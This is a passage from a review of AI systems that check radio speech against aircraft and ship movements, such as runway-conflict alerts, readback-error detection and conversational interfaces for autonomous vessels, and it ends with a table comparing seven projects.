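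*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that combines radio speech, camera images and ADS-B data on a shared clock. Pilots and controllers can take part, and researchers can replace the speech recognition, image detection or decision software without rebuilding the rest. The scenarios cover runway conflicts, vehicles and animals on the runway, converging aircraft, emergencies in flight, and intruders that don't broadcast their position.

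In one runway scenario, a controller clears an arriving aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back "19", the opposite end of the same strip, and the controller answers "roger". The controller later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. Garib and colleagues built an assistant that applies these rules:

- If the speech recognition is less than 80% confident, ask for clarification.
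- If a readback doesn't match the instruction and there is activity on the runway, issue a caution.
- If it is unclear who an instruction was for and there is activity on the runway, issue a caution.
- If the runway is occupied and an aircraft is arriving or no more than 8 seconds away, issue a warning.

If none of these applies, the assistant calculates a score:

S = 0.50V + 0.35A + 0.15C,

where V is the evidence from cameras, A the evidence from speech and C the wider traffic situation, each between 0 and 1. A score of 0.75 produces a caution and 0.50 a milder advisory.

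The fixed weights are a weakness. If fog hides the runway from the cameras, V may be zero, and S then can't exceed 0.50 however strong the other evidence is. The fallback would never issue a caution, even though poor visibility makes a conflict harder for pilots to see. A designer could reduce the cameras' weight in fog and increase the other weights.

The assistant makes its decisions without its language model, which only phrases the advisories. It can therefore report which rule it applied, and an error in the language model can't change the severity of an alert.

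The researchers ran each type of runway conflict 10 times with varying visibility and radio noise. On average, the first warning came 7.7 seconds after the conflict began, during which an aircraft landing at 130 knots travels about 510 metres. Speech caused most of the delay, because transcripts arrived 5.9 seconds after transmission, while image detection took 0.4 seconds. An assistant with more than one source could issue a first alert from the cameras or traffic data and add the spoken evidence when it arrives.

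Garib and colleagues report these delays but no rates of missed conflicts or false alarms, and they haven't yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers. Their testbed is well suited to the paired test suggested earlier for the ship, where a promise is kept in one run and broken in the other, because its scenario files specify radio calls and aircraft behaviour separately.

### Errors inside the speech channel

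Some software checks only whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small classifier with a language model that compares the controller's instruction with the pilot's readback. The system retrieves similar exchanges as examples, then compares the intended action and important details such as altitude. It can also label an exchange as unknown if the exchange fits no category from its training.

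On partly synthetic data, the system classified 91.05% of exchanges correctly and corrected 96.63% of the faulty readbacks. It doesn't use tracks. The following examples show what a track could add when a controller tells a pilot to climb to 25,000 feet.

| Pilot's readback | What the aircraft does | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 feet | Climbs past 25,000 | The pilot misheard |
| 35,000 feet | Levels off at 25,000 | The pilot misspoke |
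| 25,000 feet | Climbs past 25,000 | Something went wrong after the readback |

A readback monitor can't catch the error in the third row, but it can catch those in the first two much sooner than a check on the track can. If the aircraft starts at 20,000 feet and climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it takes 2.5 minutes for the track to contradict the instruction, while the readback reveals the misunderstanding within seconds. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which readback monitoring became more effective when it also used information about the flight.

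The percentage of correct answers can also hide how serious the mistakes are. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. They used the ratings to weight errors in 500 controller messages, so getting the aircraft's identity or altitude wrong counts much more than naming the wrong controller.

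Let s be the share of the total weight that a model gets wrong in an instruction. An ordinary weighted score is 1 − s. The score that Chang and colleagues prefer is approximately

10^(−5s).

If a model changes "descend flight level 240" to 250, s is about 0.32. The ordinary score is still 0.68, but the new one is only 0.02, so getting several minor details right can no longer make up for a wrong altitude. If the model writes "Singapore Tower" where the controller said "Singapore Ground", the ordinary score is 0.92 and the new one is 0.39.

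The 5 in the formula comes from a small constant that the researchers added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a 2 in place of the 5, the altitude error would score about 0.23. They report that their main rankings stayed stable when they varied the constant. Across 200 model outputs, the new score correlated with controllers' ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary weighted score and 0.44 for a standard measure that weights every item equally.

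The choice of score can change how reliable a model appears. Qwen3-8B, one of eight models tested, scored 0.308 on the standard measure but 0.109 on the new one. Training that gave more weight to serious errors reduced the gap but didn't close it.

Chang and colleagues also created 1,000 instruction-and-readback pairs, 700 of them with deliberate errors, and measured how often models underestimated the risk. An equivalent test for the ship's agent would penalize confusing port with starboard far more than missing a greeting. The agent could ask for a repeat whenever its speech recognition is unsure of a word that would change its course.

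### Ships that answer the radio

Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, propose letting other ships and shore stations ask an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions in ordinary language. Its human operators would then have fewer radio conversations to handle.

The researchers tested a prototype in a ship simulator and compared it with a human officer in the same scenario. *AI in marine radio* (Boerger, 2025) reports that participants trusted the system much less than the officer. This would be a problem if the system was as reliable as the officer, because a crew might ignore a correct message, but the lower trust may have been appropriate if the system made more mistakes. The researchers stress that such a system will be ready for widespread use only when it is as safe as a conventionally crewed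 ship.

The system is meant to explain the ship's own plans, so here the agent is the speaker, and the officer on the other ship has to decide whether to believe it when it promises to turn. The agent has one advantage over a human speaker, because its software can check each sentence against the planned route before transmitting it. The software can block a message about turning to port when the planned turn is to starboard. It should also send a correction if the plan changes later, which the ferry's officer failed to do in one of the CHIRP cases.

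Lee, Zaman and Kim propose a similar combination of speech recognition, a language model and synthetic speech. *MARQA* goes further by helping an autonomous ship agree on a manoeuvre with a crewed one. It explores possible manoeuvres, assesses them for safety, efficiency and compliance with the COLREGs, and uses a language model to choose one and explain it. The system is meant for imminent danger or unusual circumstances in which strict compliance is impractical. In these situations, the ships also have the least time to recover from a misunderstood agreement.

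A British project planned to test this kind of system at sea. SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) reports that Marine AI would try natural-language radio on its vessel Oceanus12 and supporting craft. In RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice*, technical director Oliver Thompson says that uncrewed vessels can operate safely alongside conventional ones only if people can understand them. Uncrewed vessels will also need to check whether the replies they receive are true. A sea trial could test this by having a supporting craft at a safe distance sometimes promise a turn and not make it.

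### How the systems compare

The table covers the seven main projects. No software in these projects has taken control of a real ship or aircraft because a radio call contradicted a track.

| System | Inputs | Did it test speech that contradicts movement? | Who decides? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Maritime Copilot | Dialogue and ship motion | This is its purpose; the test used highly ambiguous scenarios | Human supervisor | 13 people in a 2D simulation |
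| Goal prediction (Sangeetha and colleagues) | Radio calls and aircraft tracks | No, only shuffled calls | Nobody yet, as it only makes predictions | Recordings from one airport |
| Half Moon Bay (Darrell and colleagues) | Transcripts and weather; tracks and a chart in one example | Not in the scored test | People reviewing the flight afterwards | 94 synthetic scenarios and one real recording |
| AIRHILT | Radio, cameras and ADS-B | Partly, through clearances that conflict with runway traffic | Pilot or controller, after an alert | 10 simulated runs per type of runway conflict |
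| SCOPE | Instructions and readbacks | No | Controller | Partly synthetic exchanges |
| Consequence-aware scoring (Chang and colleagues) | Controller messages and readbacks | No | Nobody, as it only evaluates models | 500 messages, 1,000 readbacks and ratings from 40 controllers |
| Norwegian radio system (Hodne and colleagues) | Spoken questions and the ship's own plans | Not its purpose | The system answers by itself | Simulator comparison with a human officer |
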